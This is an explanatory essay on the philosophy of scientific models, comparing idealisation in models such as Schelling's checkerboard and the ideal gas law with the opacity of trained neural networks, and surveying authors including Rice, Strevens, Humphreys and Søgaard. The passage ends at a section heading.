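# Which parts of a model may stay opaque, in science and in machine learning

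## Scientific models, trained models and their targets

A scientific model is something people use to draw conclusions about a part of the world, called the model's target. It can be a set of equations, a computer program, a physical object or a trained neural network. No model matches its target in every respect, and many models contain parts whose workings their users never examine. A climate scientist, for example, can run a simulation for years without knowing how the software multiplies two numbers. Even the people who build neural networks cannot explain how most of the internal parts affect the output. This lack of knowledge is called opacity, and philosophers disagree about how much of it is harmless.

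### What a model stands for

Some models are physical objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a small wooden car that engineers put in a wind tunnel to study the aerodynamics of a real one. The wooden car's shape corresponds to the real car's shape, but the wood doesn't correspond to anything in the real car, so an engineer would be wrong to infer from it that real cars float.

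Even when part of a model corresponds to part of its target, translating between them can take work. Engineers who pull a 1:100 model of a ship through water cannot multiply the resistance they measure by a hundred to get the resistance on the real ship. The relation between the two quantities is complicated and nonlinear, and finding it requires a separate study. To learn about a target from a model, the user must therefore first find out something about the model and then translate it into a claim about the target, using a key that pairs parts of the model with parts of the world.

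The key is often incomplete. Physicists have long pictured a gas as a swarm of billiard balls, and the philosopher Mary Hesse used this picture to sort the features of a model. Mass carries over from balls to molecules, but colour does not, since molecules have none. For other features, nobody yet knows, such as whether molecules scatter off each other as balls of that size would. Hesse thought these features the most useful for research because they suggest what to test next.

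The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) sets out several rival accounts of what makes one thing represent another. To follow the debate about opacity, it is enough to say that part of a model stands for part of the target when the model's users treat facts about the model part as claims about the target part.

### Schelling's checkerboard

The standard example in this debate is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which anyone can run by hand. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling 1971) asks what kinds of segregation can arise when individuals choose where to live and nobody organises the result. Schelling scattered two kinds of counters at random over a grid, left some squares empty, and moved the counters by a simple rule.

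Schelling tried several versions of the rule. The philosopher Sullivan uses a threshold of 30% in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. A counter's neighbours are the counters on the squares around it, at most eight. If fewer than 30% of them are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square or, in Schelling's stricter wording, to the nearest empty square where it would meet the threshold. The rule is applied to one counter after another until none moves. A counter with eight neighbours moves if two of them are of its own kind (25%) and stays if three are (37.5%).

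In the key to this model, counters of the two kinds stand for people of two races, and empty squares stand for houses that are ready to move into. The threshold stands for a rather mild preference about neighbours, since a person with this preference will stay put when up to 70% of the neighbours are of the other race. If the counters are coins, the metal they are made of does not represent anything.

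The board becomes segregated. In the version that comes with NetLogo, a programming environment for simulations, a threshold of 30% leads to neighbourhoods in which, on average, about 70% of a counter's neighbours are like itself. This happens because each move affects other counters. When a counter leaves, nearby counters of its own kind lose a like neighbour, and some may fall below the threshold and have to move too. Where it arrives, counters of its own kind gain a like neighbour and become more likely to stay, while counters of the other kind can be pushed below their threshold, so small clusters tend to grow.

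Schelling's own figures come from boards he worked by hand. One had 208 squares, 138 counters and a threshold of one half. At the start, about half of an average counter's neighbours were like itself, and 43 counters were below the threshold. When the counters stopped moving, the average share of like neighbours had risen to four-fifths or a little more, and the number of counters with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. Hayes (2013) also reports about 80% like neighbours when residents would be happy with an even mix.

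At a threshold of about one-third, though, Schelling found only slight segregation, with fewer than three like neighbours for every two unlike ones. That is under 60%, well below the NetLogo figure for a similar threshold. He warned that his samples were too small for serious generalisation, and the two set-ups may differ in other details. The safe conclusion is that the counters end up more segregated than any counter's threshold requires, by an amount that depends on the threshold and the set-up.

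### How a neural network is built and trained

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. One of Sullivan's examples is a network that classifies photographs of moles as melanoma (a skin cancer) or harmless. Its inputs are numbers that describe the photograph's pixels, and its output is typically a score for each category.

Layers of small computing units, called nodes, lie between the input and the output. In the simplest design, every node receives a number from each node in the layer before. It multiplies each number by a weight, which sets how much that connection counts, and adds up the products. It then applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. One common function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If a node receives 0.5 and 0.2, and its weights are 2 and −1, the sum is 1.0 − 0.2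 = 0.8, and the node passes on 0.8. With the two weights swapped, the sum is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, and the node passes on zero. Changing the weights can therefore change the verdict on the same photograph.

The difficulty here is the number of steps, each of which is no harder than school arithmetic. According to Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, networks typically have millions of weights, and the largest have trillions.

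Nobody could choose so many numbers by hand, and nobody tries. The weights usually start out random, so the first verdicts are worthless. Training then corrects them, roughly as follows:

1. The program runs the network on photographs for which the right answer is already known.
2. It measures how far the network's output is from that answer.
3. It works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. This is backpropagation.
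4. It shifts each weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller. This is gradient descent.

The program repeats the cycle over a great many examples until the error stops falling by much.

A network with millions of adjustable weights can do well on its training photographs by fitting their accidental quirks, which is called overfitting. One way to make this less likely is dropout, in which the program leaves out a random selection of nodes or connections during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. After training, the modeller tests the network on photographs that were not used in training and counts the mistakes.

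This test is good within limits. It relies on an assumption, which Sullivan states, that a model that fits a large enough set of examples will also fit new ones. That is reasonable only if the new cases resemble the old ones. The melanoma network learned mostly from pictures of white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones. A high score on more pictures of white skin would not have revealed this problem.

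### Who wrote the rule

Schelling chose his rule, so he could write it down before running the model and change the threshold to see what happened. He always knew what the counters were doing and why, but he had to run the model to find out which pattern would appear. Neural networks are therefore not the only models that can surprise their makers.

The builder of a network makes choices too, including how many layers it has, how many nodes go in each, which function the nodes apply, how to code the inputs and how to run the training. But training, not the builder, sets the weights, and these hold most of what distinguishes a network that recognises melanoma from one of the same design that recognises dogs. The finished network follows a definite procedure, in that the same photograph gives the same result each time, but no person wrote that procedure, and printing out all the weights would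 not make it readable.

A network builder could approach Schelling's problem by collecting maps of thousands of cities at two dates and training a network to produce the later map from the earlier one. If training succeeds, the network will produce accurate maps of segregated cities, but no line in it will read "30%". Some combination of weights may act as such a threshold, or the network may rely on something else entirely, such as the position of railway lines. The builder would have to investigate her own model to find out.

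The key that pairs model with target also differs in a neural network. It is as clear as Schelling's at the input and output, where pixel values stand for a patch of skin and the output stands for a diagnosis. For the layers in between, there is mostly no such key. Buijsman and Durán point out that these networks contain no explicit representation of physical quantities, whereas an ordinary statistical model still has named quantities, even though it may also take its numbers from data. Neuroscience is a partial exception, since some philosophers take artificial neurons as simplified stand-ins for real ones. The inside of a network can also have some order. In a standard image classifier, early layers pick out lines and edges, and later layers pick out larger arrangements. But people discover such correspondences after training, if at all, while Schelling built his into the checkerboard from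 the start.

### Three aims and two questions

Whether this matters depends on what someone wants from the model. One aim is to predict something nobody has checked yet, such as whether a mole is malignant or what shape a protein will fold into. A prediction is good if it turns out to be true, however the model arrived at it.

Explaining something takes more than predicting it. An explanation answers a question about why or how something happens. On the philosopher James Woodward's account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it does this by showing what difference it would have made if the factors it cites had been different. For example, someone who can say whether a city would still be segregated if its residents stopped caring who lived next door has part of an explanation of its segregation. A correct forecast of next year's census map does not answer that question.

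The remaining aim is understanding, which is something a person has. Michael Strevens holds that a person understands a phenomenon only by grasping a correct explanation of it. Others, including Catherine Elgin and Peter Lipton, think understanding can come without explanation. Biological classification is a fair example of this. Someone who learns how biologists sort organisms into species understands the living world better, though the sorting does not explain why any species exists. The disagreement affects how much to expect of neural networks, since a network that finds unknown correlations could add to understanding in the looser sense without explaining anything.

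A model can predict a phenomenon well without explaining how it happens, and it can help explain a phenomenon that it predicts badly. AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the folded shape of proteins, is accurate for almost all of them. Yet the biologists Anastassis Perrakis and Titia Sixma, quoted by Buijsman and Durán, observe that it has learned the results of folding and not how folding happens. For example, it gives the right shape for a single chain of haemoglobin, even though the chain would never have that shape in nature on its own or without the heme group. Schelling's model is a toy model, a kind that usually predicts badly. No one would use it to forecast which streets will change, but it offers a possible explanation of why streets change at all.

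A person might also want to know either how a model works or how its target works. A few sentences can fully explain how Schelling's checkerboard works, but they leave open how real cities became segregated. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and he did not claim that these were less powerful than the individual choices he studied. The notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) goes much further. It calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America began. Those judgments are consistent, because someone can know everything about the model's rule and still need evidence from real cities to tell whether anything like it was at work there.

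With trained networks, even the first question, how the model works, is hard to answer. Joel Dudley, who helped to build Deep Patient, a network that predicts disease from medical records, said of such work, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". The field of explainable AI tries to address this problem, and it usually explains the model rather than the thing being modelled. For example, a picture that marks the pixels with the most influence on a diagnosis of melanoma helps to explain how the network reached that diagnosis, but not why moles of that kind turn malignant.

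The dispute over opaque models is largely about whether someone who cannot answer the first question can still answer the second. Even people who only want predictions may need to answer at least one of them. Climate scientists trained a network to stand in for a slow part of a climate model, and according to Buijsman and Durán it failed once the sea surface was more than 4 kelvin warmer than in the training data. Users of the network needed to know about this limit, even if they knew none of its weights. A researcher who hoped to use the same network to learn how clouds form would need to know much more. Which gaps in our knowledge of a model matter, then, and for which aim?

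## Why models leave things out

Modellers leave some things out deliberately, as Schelling did with organised discrimination in his checkerboard model of segregation. Others go further and put in things they know to be false, such as gas molecules with no size. Whether this is harmful depends on how the model departs from the truth and on what someone wants to learn from it.

### Abstraction, idealisation and approximation

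Abstraction means leaving a property of the target out of the model without saying anything false about that property. Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation omits what the residents eat, so someone who uses it makes no claim about their food.

Idealisation means putting something into a model that the modeller knows is false of the target. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), describes it as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. A physicist who calculates the fall of a stone as if there were no air is idealising. Idealisation can be hard to tell apart from abstraction. Leaving air resistance out of the calculation treats it as zero, even though it looks like a simple omission, because the calculation adds up the forces on the stone.

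An approximation is an inexact description of the target, such as "about 40 bar". Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, separates it from idealisation by asking whether a second system has come in. On his account, an idealisation is another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. His example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the friction:

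dv/dt = g − kv

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small and the fall has just begun, the first term gives nearly all of the velocity, so v = gt is a good approximation. With g at 9.8 metres per second squared and k at 0.01 per second, it gives 9.8 metres per second after one second, compared with 9.75 from the full equation. So far the equation describes only one body. If the physicist imagines a second body falling in a vacuum, which obeys v = gt exactly, and uses it to reason about the first, she has turned the approximation into an idealisation.

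The distinction between an inexact description and an imaginary system matters even when both give the same number, because an imaginary system has other properties too, and sometimes the system a modeller wants does not exist. Biologists describe the growth of a bacterial colony with a smooth exponential curve, which is slightly wrong because bacteria come in whole numbers. The fit gets better as the colony grows. That doesn't mean the curve would fit an infinite colony perfectly, because the equation then reduces to "infinity = infinity".

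Norton also describes a case in which the imaginary system exists but is misleading. As a ball of radius 1 is stretched in one direction, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. A ball stretched without end becomes an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Someone who used the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long stretched ball would get a figure about 15% too low.

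Norton uses "idealisation" more narrowly than Weisberg does. The two uses mostly cover the same cases, because a set of deliberately false assumptions usually describes some simpler system. Norton warns that modellers should check that their assumptions do describe such a system.

### One mole of carbon dioxide

The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas:

PV = nRT

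Here n is the amount of gas in moles and R is a constant, 0.08314 when volume is in litres, pressure in bar (one bar is roughly the pressure of the air at sea level) and temperature in kelvin. Physicists derive the law by assuming, among other things, that the molecules take up no room and do not attract each other. Both assumptions are false. Van der Waals' equation corrects for them:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²

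The constant b stands for the volume a mole of molecules takes up. Subtracting it leaves less space, which raises the pressure. The constant a stands for the attraction between molecules, which lowers the pressure. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.64 litres² bar per mole² and b is about 0.0427 litres per mole.

One mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) at 300 K, a warm room temperature, has an nRT of 24.943. In a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 24.943/25 = 0.998 bar, and van der Waals' equation gives 0.9994 − 0.0058 = 0.994 bar. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 24.943/0.5 = 49.9 bar, and van der Waals' equation gives 54.54 − 14.56 = 39.98 bar.

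| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Ideal figure too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | 0.4% |
| 10 litres | 2.49 bar | 2.47 bar | 1% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 25% |

The same two false assumptions are used in every row, but the molecules are more crowded in the smaller containers. The half-litre container holds as many of them as the 25-litre one in a fiftieth of the space. At low density, the relative error is roughly (a/RT − b)/V, which at this temperature is 0.103 divided by the volume in litres. The ideal gas law's range of validity therefore depends on the accuracy needed. For this gas, the law can be used down to about 10 litres per mole if an error of 1% is acceptable, but only down to about 100 litres per mole if the error must be within 0.1%.

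Van der Waals' equation is itself a model, so the comparison shows how much two particular omissions matter, not the exact pressure of real carbon dioxide. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (Rice, 2019) reports a definition that fits this comparison. The philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealisation harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value. By that definition, whether "molecules take up no room" is harmless depends on the conditions and on how much error is tolerable.

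Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, distinguishes several things a modeller might mean by an idealizing assumption, such as that gas molecules have no size, even if the wording is the same. When the gas fills 25 litres, a chemist can mean that the size of the molecules is negligible. At half a litre it isn't negligible, but she might still use the assumption to keep the mathematics manageable or as an early step towards a better model.

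### Weisberg's three kinds

Weisberg sorts idealisations by what the modeller is trying to achieve and by whether she plans to take the falsehood out again.

Galilean idealisation is simplifying a model with the intention of correcting it later. The idea comes from the philosopher Ernan McMullin and is named after Galileo, who reasoned about perfectly smooth balls on perfectly smooth planes. A physicist who treats a pendulum as if there were no friction or air can add terms for them one at a time, and the predictions should improve with each addition. McMullin took this as support for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true, because it would be odd for obvious corrections to keep improving a model that had nothing right in it.

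In minimalist idealisation, the modeller keeps only the core causes of a phenomenon and leaves the rest out for good, because more detail would make the explanation worse even if it made the prediction better. Schelling's checkerboard counts as a minimalist model of a city's segregation only if mild preferences about neighbours were among the core causes of that segregation.

In multiple-models idealisation, scientists keep several models of the same target whose assumptions cannot all be true. Nuclear physicists, for example, model the atomic nucleus both as a drop of liquid and as a set of particles moving in separate shells, rather like electrons in an atom. The drop model helps explain how a heavy nucleus splits, and the shell model helps explain why certain numbers of particles make a nucleus unusually stable.

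A single assumption can fall under more than one of these headings. An engineer designing a tank for carbon dioxide at 40 bar will want to correct the assumption that molecules have no size, but a teacher explaining why squeezing a gas raises its pressure has no reason to.

### Why modellers accept falsehoods

The simplest reason is that the true description is too hard to use. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and no one could write down the equations of motion for all of them, let alone solve them. Even for three bodies that attract each other by gravity, no simple formula describes the motion in general. This reason depends on what people can compute, so a faster computer can remove it.

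The philosopher Michael Strevens gives a reason that a faster computer would leave untouched. On his account, an explanation of an event is a set of statements about causes and laws from which the event follows, where the derivation mirrors the way the event came about. To find out which causes matter, take such a set and remove statements, or make them vaguer, for as long as the event still follows from what is left. The causes that survive are the difference-makers, and they are what belongs in the explanation. (Scientists have more formal tests of whether a detail matters.)

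On this view, an idealised model has a true part, which lists the difference-makers, and a false part, which indicates what makes no difference. Strevens's main example is Boyle's law, by which the pressure of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. Textbook derivations often leave out collisions between molecules. Molecules in a real gas collide constantly, but in a thin gas the law follows with or without the collisions. A reader who knows that collisions happen, and sees that the derivation works without them, learns that they make no difference to the law. A derivation that included all the collisions would obscure this.

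Strevens's defence is persuasive for collisions and Boyle's law, but less so for the half-litre container, where the size of the molecules makes a difference to the pressure. He can answer that the ideal gas law is the wrong model for explaining why the pressure is 40 bar. That seems right, but it means his defence covers only idealisations that pass his test.

Angela Potochnik thinks scientists also misrepresent factors that do make a difference, and that they are often right to. She argues that most events have many interacting causes, while people have limited minds and learn best from simple patterns, so researchers pick out the pattern they care about and simplify the rest. For example, biologists who study how natural selection shapes the way animals compete often treat the animals as if they reproduced asexually. The genetics of sexual reproduction affects how this behaviour evolves,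 but these biologists are not studying it. Geneticists have other models for it, which simplify selection instead. According to Rice, Potochnik still requires an explanation to account for every cause that significantly influences the event, though not necessarily by describing each one accurately.

Potochnik and Strevens disagree about what determines which falsehoods are acceptable. Strevens thinks the facts about the causes settle this once someone has said exactly what is to be explained, while Potochnik thinks the researchers' interests also help to settle it.

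Catherine Elgin (not the Elgin who wrote with Sober) compares a good model to a paint shop's colour card. The card is an example of a colour and draws attention to it. It also has a size and a price, but customers know to ignore these. In the same way, an ideal gas displays how pressure depends on temperature and volume more clearly than any real gas could. Elgin calls such models "felicitous falsehoods". She concludes that understanding is not "factive", meaning that people can understand something through claims that are not true.

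Philosophers broadly agree that idealised models can help people understand things, which Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls the consensus view. They disagree about whether the models' falsehoods are part of the understanding or only a means to it. Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, argues against Elgin that scientists often extract true claims from thoroughly false models, and that the understanding lies in those claims.

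### Rice's objection

Strevens's defence works only if we can divide a model into a true part that explains and a false part that affects nothing important. Rice calls this assumption the standard view in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. His later paper on decomposition argues that many of the best models cannot be divided this way.

Rice breaks the standard view into three assumptions. The first is that the important factors in the target can be separated from the unimportant ones. The second is that the accurate parts of the model can be separated from the inaccurate ones. The third is that these two divisions match, so that the inaccurate parts distort only unimportant factors. Rice sets aside the first assumption, which he regards as metaphysics, and argues against the other two.

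Rice argues against separable parts with the example of the ideal gas law. He lists six idealising assumptions behind it, including that the velocities of the molecules are statistically independent. Physicists need this assumption to derive the distribution of molecular velocities from the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Rice infers that removing the falsehoods would not leave an accurate remainder that still explained the gas.

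The example may not support his point as fully as he wants. The elementary derivation of gas pressure uses only the average squared speed and the fact that molecules move equally in all directions, so it would still work if the velocities had a different distribution. His point does hold for the full distribution of speeds.

Rice uses the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics to show that the divisions don't match. Suppose a gene has two variants, A1 and A2, which make up shares p and q of all the copies in a population. According to the model, a proportion p² of individuals have two copies of A1, 2pq have one of each, and q² have two copies of A2. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, these proportions are 36%, 48% and 16%. The share of A1 in the next generation is then 0.36 plus half of 0.48, which is 0.6 again. The derivation assumes an infinitely large population that mates at random, with no selection,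 mutation or migration. But every real population is finite, so the shares drift by chance, and Rice concludes that the model distorts a factor that makes a difference in every real case.

How much difference drift makes depends on the size of the population. With p at 0.6 and 50 individuals, chance typically changes the share of A1 by about five percentage points in one generation. With five million individuals, the change is typically less than 0.02 percentage points. Assuming an infinite population is therefore a serious error for the small group but a trivial one for the large group over a few generations, much as ignoring molecular size is a serious error at half a litre and a trivial one at 25 litres. Rice is right that drift is never absent, but a factor that is always present can still be too small to matter for a given question.

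Rice thinks such models can still be useful, and his alternative account relies on universality, the fact that systems with very different parts can show the same large-scale behaviour. If a model and its target belong to the same group of such systems, called a universality class, scientists can learn about the target from the model even though the model gets the parts wrong. D'Alessandro (2022), in a review of Rice's book *Leveraging Distortions*, retells the book's example of meltwater ponds on sea ice. Nobody can follow the melting in detail, but the ponds belong to a well-studied class of systems that switch quickly between simple and highly convoluted shapes, so climate scientists can work out why ponds of around 100 square metres are unstable.

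### Replies to Rice

Norton's paper, which is older than Rice's, contains an answer to one of Rice's strongest cases. When water boils, it changes abruptly from liquid to gas, and in statistical physics a perfectly sharp change appears only if the number of particles is infinite. Rice and others conclude that physicists must assume something false about a very important property. Norton denies that they need an infinite system. They calculate how the properties of finite systems behave as the number of particles grows, and use the limiting value as an approximation for a large finite system. He adds that infinite systems would be poor models of boiling water, because some of them violate the conservation of energy. Strevens concedes more in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, where he accepts that the usual theories need an addition to cover idealisations that work by taking a limit,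 and proposes one.

Elgin replies that a model's departures from its target are acceptable because they are not difference-makers. Rice (2022), answering critics of his book in *Leveraging Distortions*, objects that models distort difference-makers too, citing the rival models of the nucleus. If two models give conflicting accounts of the same important features to explain the same thing, they cannot both be right about those features. This objection is fair, but it applies only where the models compete to answer the same question.

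D'Alessandro is sympathetic to Rice but complains that Rice seldom quotes scientists who say these models explain anything, and relies instead on his own judgement and that of other philosophers. D'Alessandro also finds him inconsistent. Rice denies that Schelling's checkerboard model comes close to a complete explanation of why real cities are segregated, yet he counts a very simple grid model of fluids as explanatory, though it has well-known defects and is hardly complete either.

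In the most direct reply, Jay Odenbaugh points out that biologists can correct the Hardy–Weinberg model by making the population finite or adding selection. Rice answers that this removes the equilibrium, on which the explanation depended. He also doubts that the new model is less idealised, since its account of selection will be highly simplified too.

The carbon dioxide example partly supports both sides. It supports Rice because the errors from the ideal gas law's two false assumptions partly cancel. Correcting only the size of the molecules at half a litre gives 54.5 bar, which is further from van der Waals' 40 than the uncorrected 49.9. At about 1,025 K the errors cancel almost completely. The ideal gas law then gives 170 bar and van der Waals' equation 172, although each correction alone is about 15 bar. Checking the false assumptions one at a time can therefore mislead, and a good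 prediction does not prove that the factors a model leaves out make no difference.

But the example also shows that a chemist can find out where the law is safe to use without splitting it into true and false parts. She compares the whole law with a better equation, or with measurements, over the range she cares about. Fuller and Schulz defend a similar idea in *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021). They say that if several models make different false assumptions that together cover the relevant possibilities, and all the models give the same result, scientists can sometimes discharge the assumptions together. This method requires the modellers to know which assumptions they have made, and the users of a trained network often cannot list them.

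## What opacity is and how it differs from idealisation

Philosophers call a model opaque to a person who does not know how it works. For example, a doctor may use a trained network to classify moles without knowing what it does with a photograph. Opacity is a relation between a person and a model, whereas idealisation is a relation between a model and its target. The ideal gas law is idealised because it rests on false assumptions about gases. A chemist who uses the law can list those assumptions, but the doctor cannot write such a list for the network. Opacity and idealisation are easy to confuse because both involve relying on a model without having the whole truth.

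### Humphreys's definition

The philosopher Paul Humphreys brought the term "opacity" into the philosophy of science with his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*. Many simulations are opaque, he wrote, because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) starts from this passage. According to a review of Humphreys's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this can happen because the computer works too fast for people to follow in detail, or because there is no explicit algorithm (a step-by-step procedure) linking inputs to outputs.

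Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the more general definition that most later authors use. A process is opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". These are, roughly, the elements that bear on whether X may rely on the result. If R is the set of relevant elements, the definition is:

process is opaque to X at t ⇔ R contains at least one element that X does not know at t

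The same program can be opaque to the doctor who uses it but not to the engineer who wrote it, and it can become opaque to the engineer once she forgets how it works. One unknown relevant element is enough to make it opaque, but unknown irrelevant elements don't count, however many there are.

Whether a process is opaque therefore depends on which of its elements count as relevant. In Humphreys's example, one reader of a mathematical proof may regard a step as part of the justification, while another may find it too trivial to keep. A climate scientist who does not know how her computer divides two numbers is missing nothing relevant, provided it divides correctly. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong. The chip's inner workings had been relevant all along for anyone whose results depended on those divisions, though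 hardly anyone had thought so.

Humphreys says little about how to tell which elements of a process are relevant, except that this depends on the kind of process. Beisbart objects that an element can only be relevant to some aim. But the user's interests alone cannot determine what is relevant, because a simulation would then stop being opaque to anyone who did not care how it worked.

Beisbart also raises a dilemma about the size of the elements. A climate simulation that covers 110 years in half-hour steps has about 1.9 million steps, with a great many additions in each. If the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated climate at the end of each year, they are clearly relevant, but a scientist can know them. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, the simulation seems not to be opaque.

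The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek define opacity in a way that doesn't depend on how a simulation is divided into steps. They treat a simulation as a long argument from assumptions to a result, and call it opaque if nobody can check the argument by hand. They take the idea from the debate over the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof needed a computer to check more than a thousand configurations.

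Beisbart accepts that this avoids the dilemma but finds it too narrow, since it only restates the familiar task of verification, checking that a program solves its equations correctly. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. For example, the British climate model HadCM3 predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can know why the model gave that figure if she knows its starting state and its equations and has good evidence that the program solves them. To understand why, she would also have to be able to work out how the figure would change if, say, the model treated clouds differently, which Beisbart thinks is extremely difficult.

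Beisbart's definition covers more of what scientists complain about, but it also covers models with no hidden parts, such as Schelling's checkerboard. The checkerboard was transparent to Schelling by Humphreys's definition, but it was somewhat opaque by Beisbart's because Schelling could learn its outcome only by running it.

### Opacity that no human could remove

Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. Suppose a person needs five seconds to check an addition and works eight hours every day. She can check a million additions in about 174 days, but a billion would take her about 475 years. If every one of the billion is relevant, the longer calculation is essentially opaque to her. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings, even to groups of people working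 together.

He sometimes attributes this to the speed of computation. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet anyone can examine it afterwards. The real obstacles are the number of steps and how they depend on each other.

A result that now depends on an essentially opaque calculation may later be checkable by another method. Humphreys allows that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that now need a computer. For example, nobody could check the billion additions needed to sum the whole numbers from one to a billion, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,000,000,500,000,000 in one line. The long calculation is still too long to check, but no one has to rely on it any more.

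In many other cases people could look inside a model but decide it isn't worth the trouble. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, suggests treating this kind of ignorance as a trade-off between the benefit of an output and the effort of surveying the steps that led to it. He adds that such ignorance isn't limited to computers, since people cannot follow most of what goes on in their own brains either.

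### Secrecy, training and scale

Opacity has several causes, which call for different remedies. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reports three that Jenna Burrell distinguishes: corporate or state secrecy, a user's lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and complexity of the system. The owner can end secrecy by publishing the workings, and teaching can make up for a lack of technical knowledge, but neither helps much with scale. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, though its documentation suggests that it is not too complicated to understand.

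Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training and asks what skilled people with full access may still not know. She distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, of how the code carries it out, and of what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. Someone who knows Schelling's rule, for example, may not know how a program applies it. If two empty squares are equally near, the code has to pick one. A program that always picked the left one could make the counters drift left, and a user might mistake this for a finding about cities. Creel calls such unwanted behaviour an artifact. Someone who has read the code may still not know which starting layout produced the board on the screen, or whether the processor was one of the faulty Pentiums.

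Her division also shows where to look for errors. The detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, register about 600 million collisions a second, and software keeps only a hundred or so. Physicists have considered using deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, to make this selection. Some called the prospect "a nightmare" because nobody could reconstruct why the software had discarded a given collision. The code and hardware might work correctly while the sorting rule remained unknown.

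Creel notes that trained networks involve at least two algorithms to know about, the one that guides training and the one that training produces.

### How a network learns and what it has learned

The philosopher Florian Boge similarly separates opacity about how a network learns, meaning how training changes it in response to data, from opacity about what it has learned. He grants that the detailed workings of complex simulations can be unclear, but argues that artificial intelligence adds a new dimension of opacity. People supply a simulation's assumptions about its target, but a network's users may not know which patterns it has picked up from its data.

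In particle physics, for example, physicists trained networks on simulated collisions and gave them only basic measurements, such as momentum. The networks did nearly as well as when the physicists also supplied quantities they had worked out, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. The networks had apparently found some equivalent of those quantities, though this could not be read off the individual weights. The physicists already knew what to look for in this case, but they would not know if a network had found a pattern that no one had thought of.

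*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) makes a related distinction between two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data. Søgaard looks for the causes of opacity by taking a simple, transparent model, adding one suspected property, and asking whether the model has become opaque.

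He tries out five properties of networks in this way. He finds that size is sufficient for inference-opacity. A small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow, but nobody can take in a tree with a million questions. Continuous values, nonlinear functions and nodes without a fixed meaning are not enough by themselves, because small models with these properties are still easy to follow. The property that is sufficient for training-opacity is learning from small batches of data in a way that depends on their order.

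A model with a single weight, w, shows that opacity and idealisation can occur one without the other. Its output is w times the input. The weight starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards the value that would have given the right answer. Suppose there are two examples, A and B, both with an input of 1. The right answer is 1 for A and 0 for B.

| Order of examples | Weight after the first | Weight after the second |
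|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.5 |

Anyone can see how the finished model makes predictions, since it multiplies the input by 0.25 or 0.5. But an expert who sees only the 0.25 cannot tell which examples produced it or in what order. Averaging the right answers would give 0.5 in either order, and the expert could recompute that from the data. Conversely, the large decision tree is inference-opaque, but its builder can usually trace any question in it to statistics of the training data.

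A complete record of the training would remove the opacity in such a small model, so part of the opacity Søgaard describes comes from not keeping records. But for a network with millions of weights, the record would be too long for anyone to take in.

Søgaard concludes, against Boge, that networks share their opacity with other large models. Boge can reply that each question in a decision tree is about a named property, such as the width of a mole, while a node deep inside a network has no such name. Søgaard answers that an unnamed node is no worse than any quantity that combines others, such as mass, which is volume times density. He thinks people lose track only when a node combines too many inputs, which is again a problem of size. His answer works well for small networks. It is less convincing when a large network has found a pattern for which scientists have no concept, because making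 the network smaller would not supply the concept.

### Learning opacity

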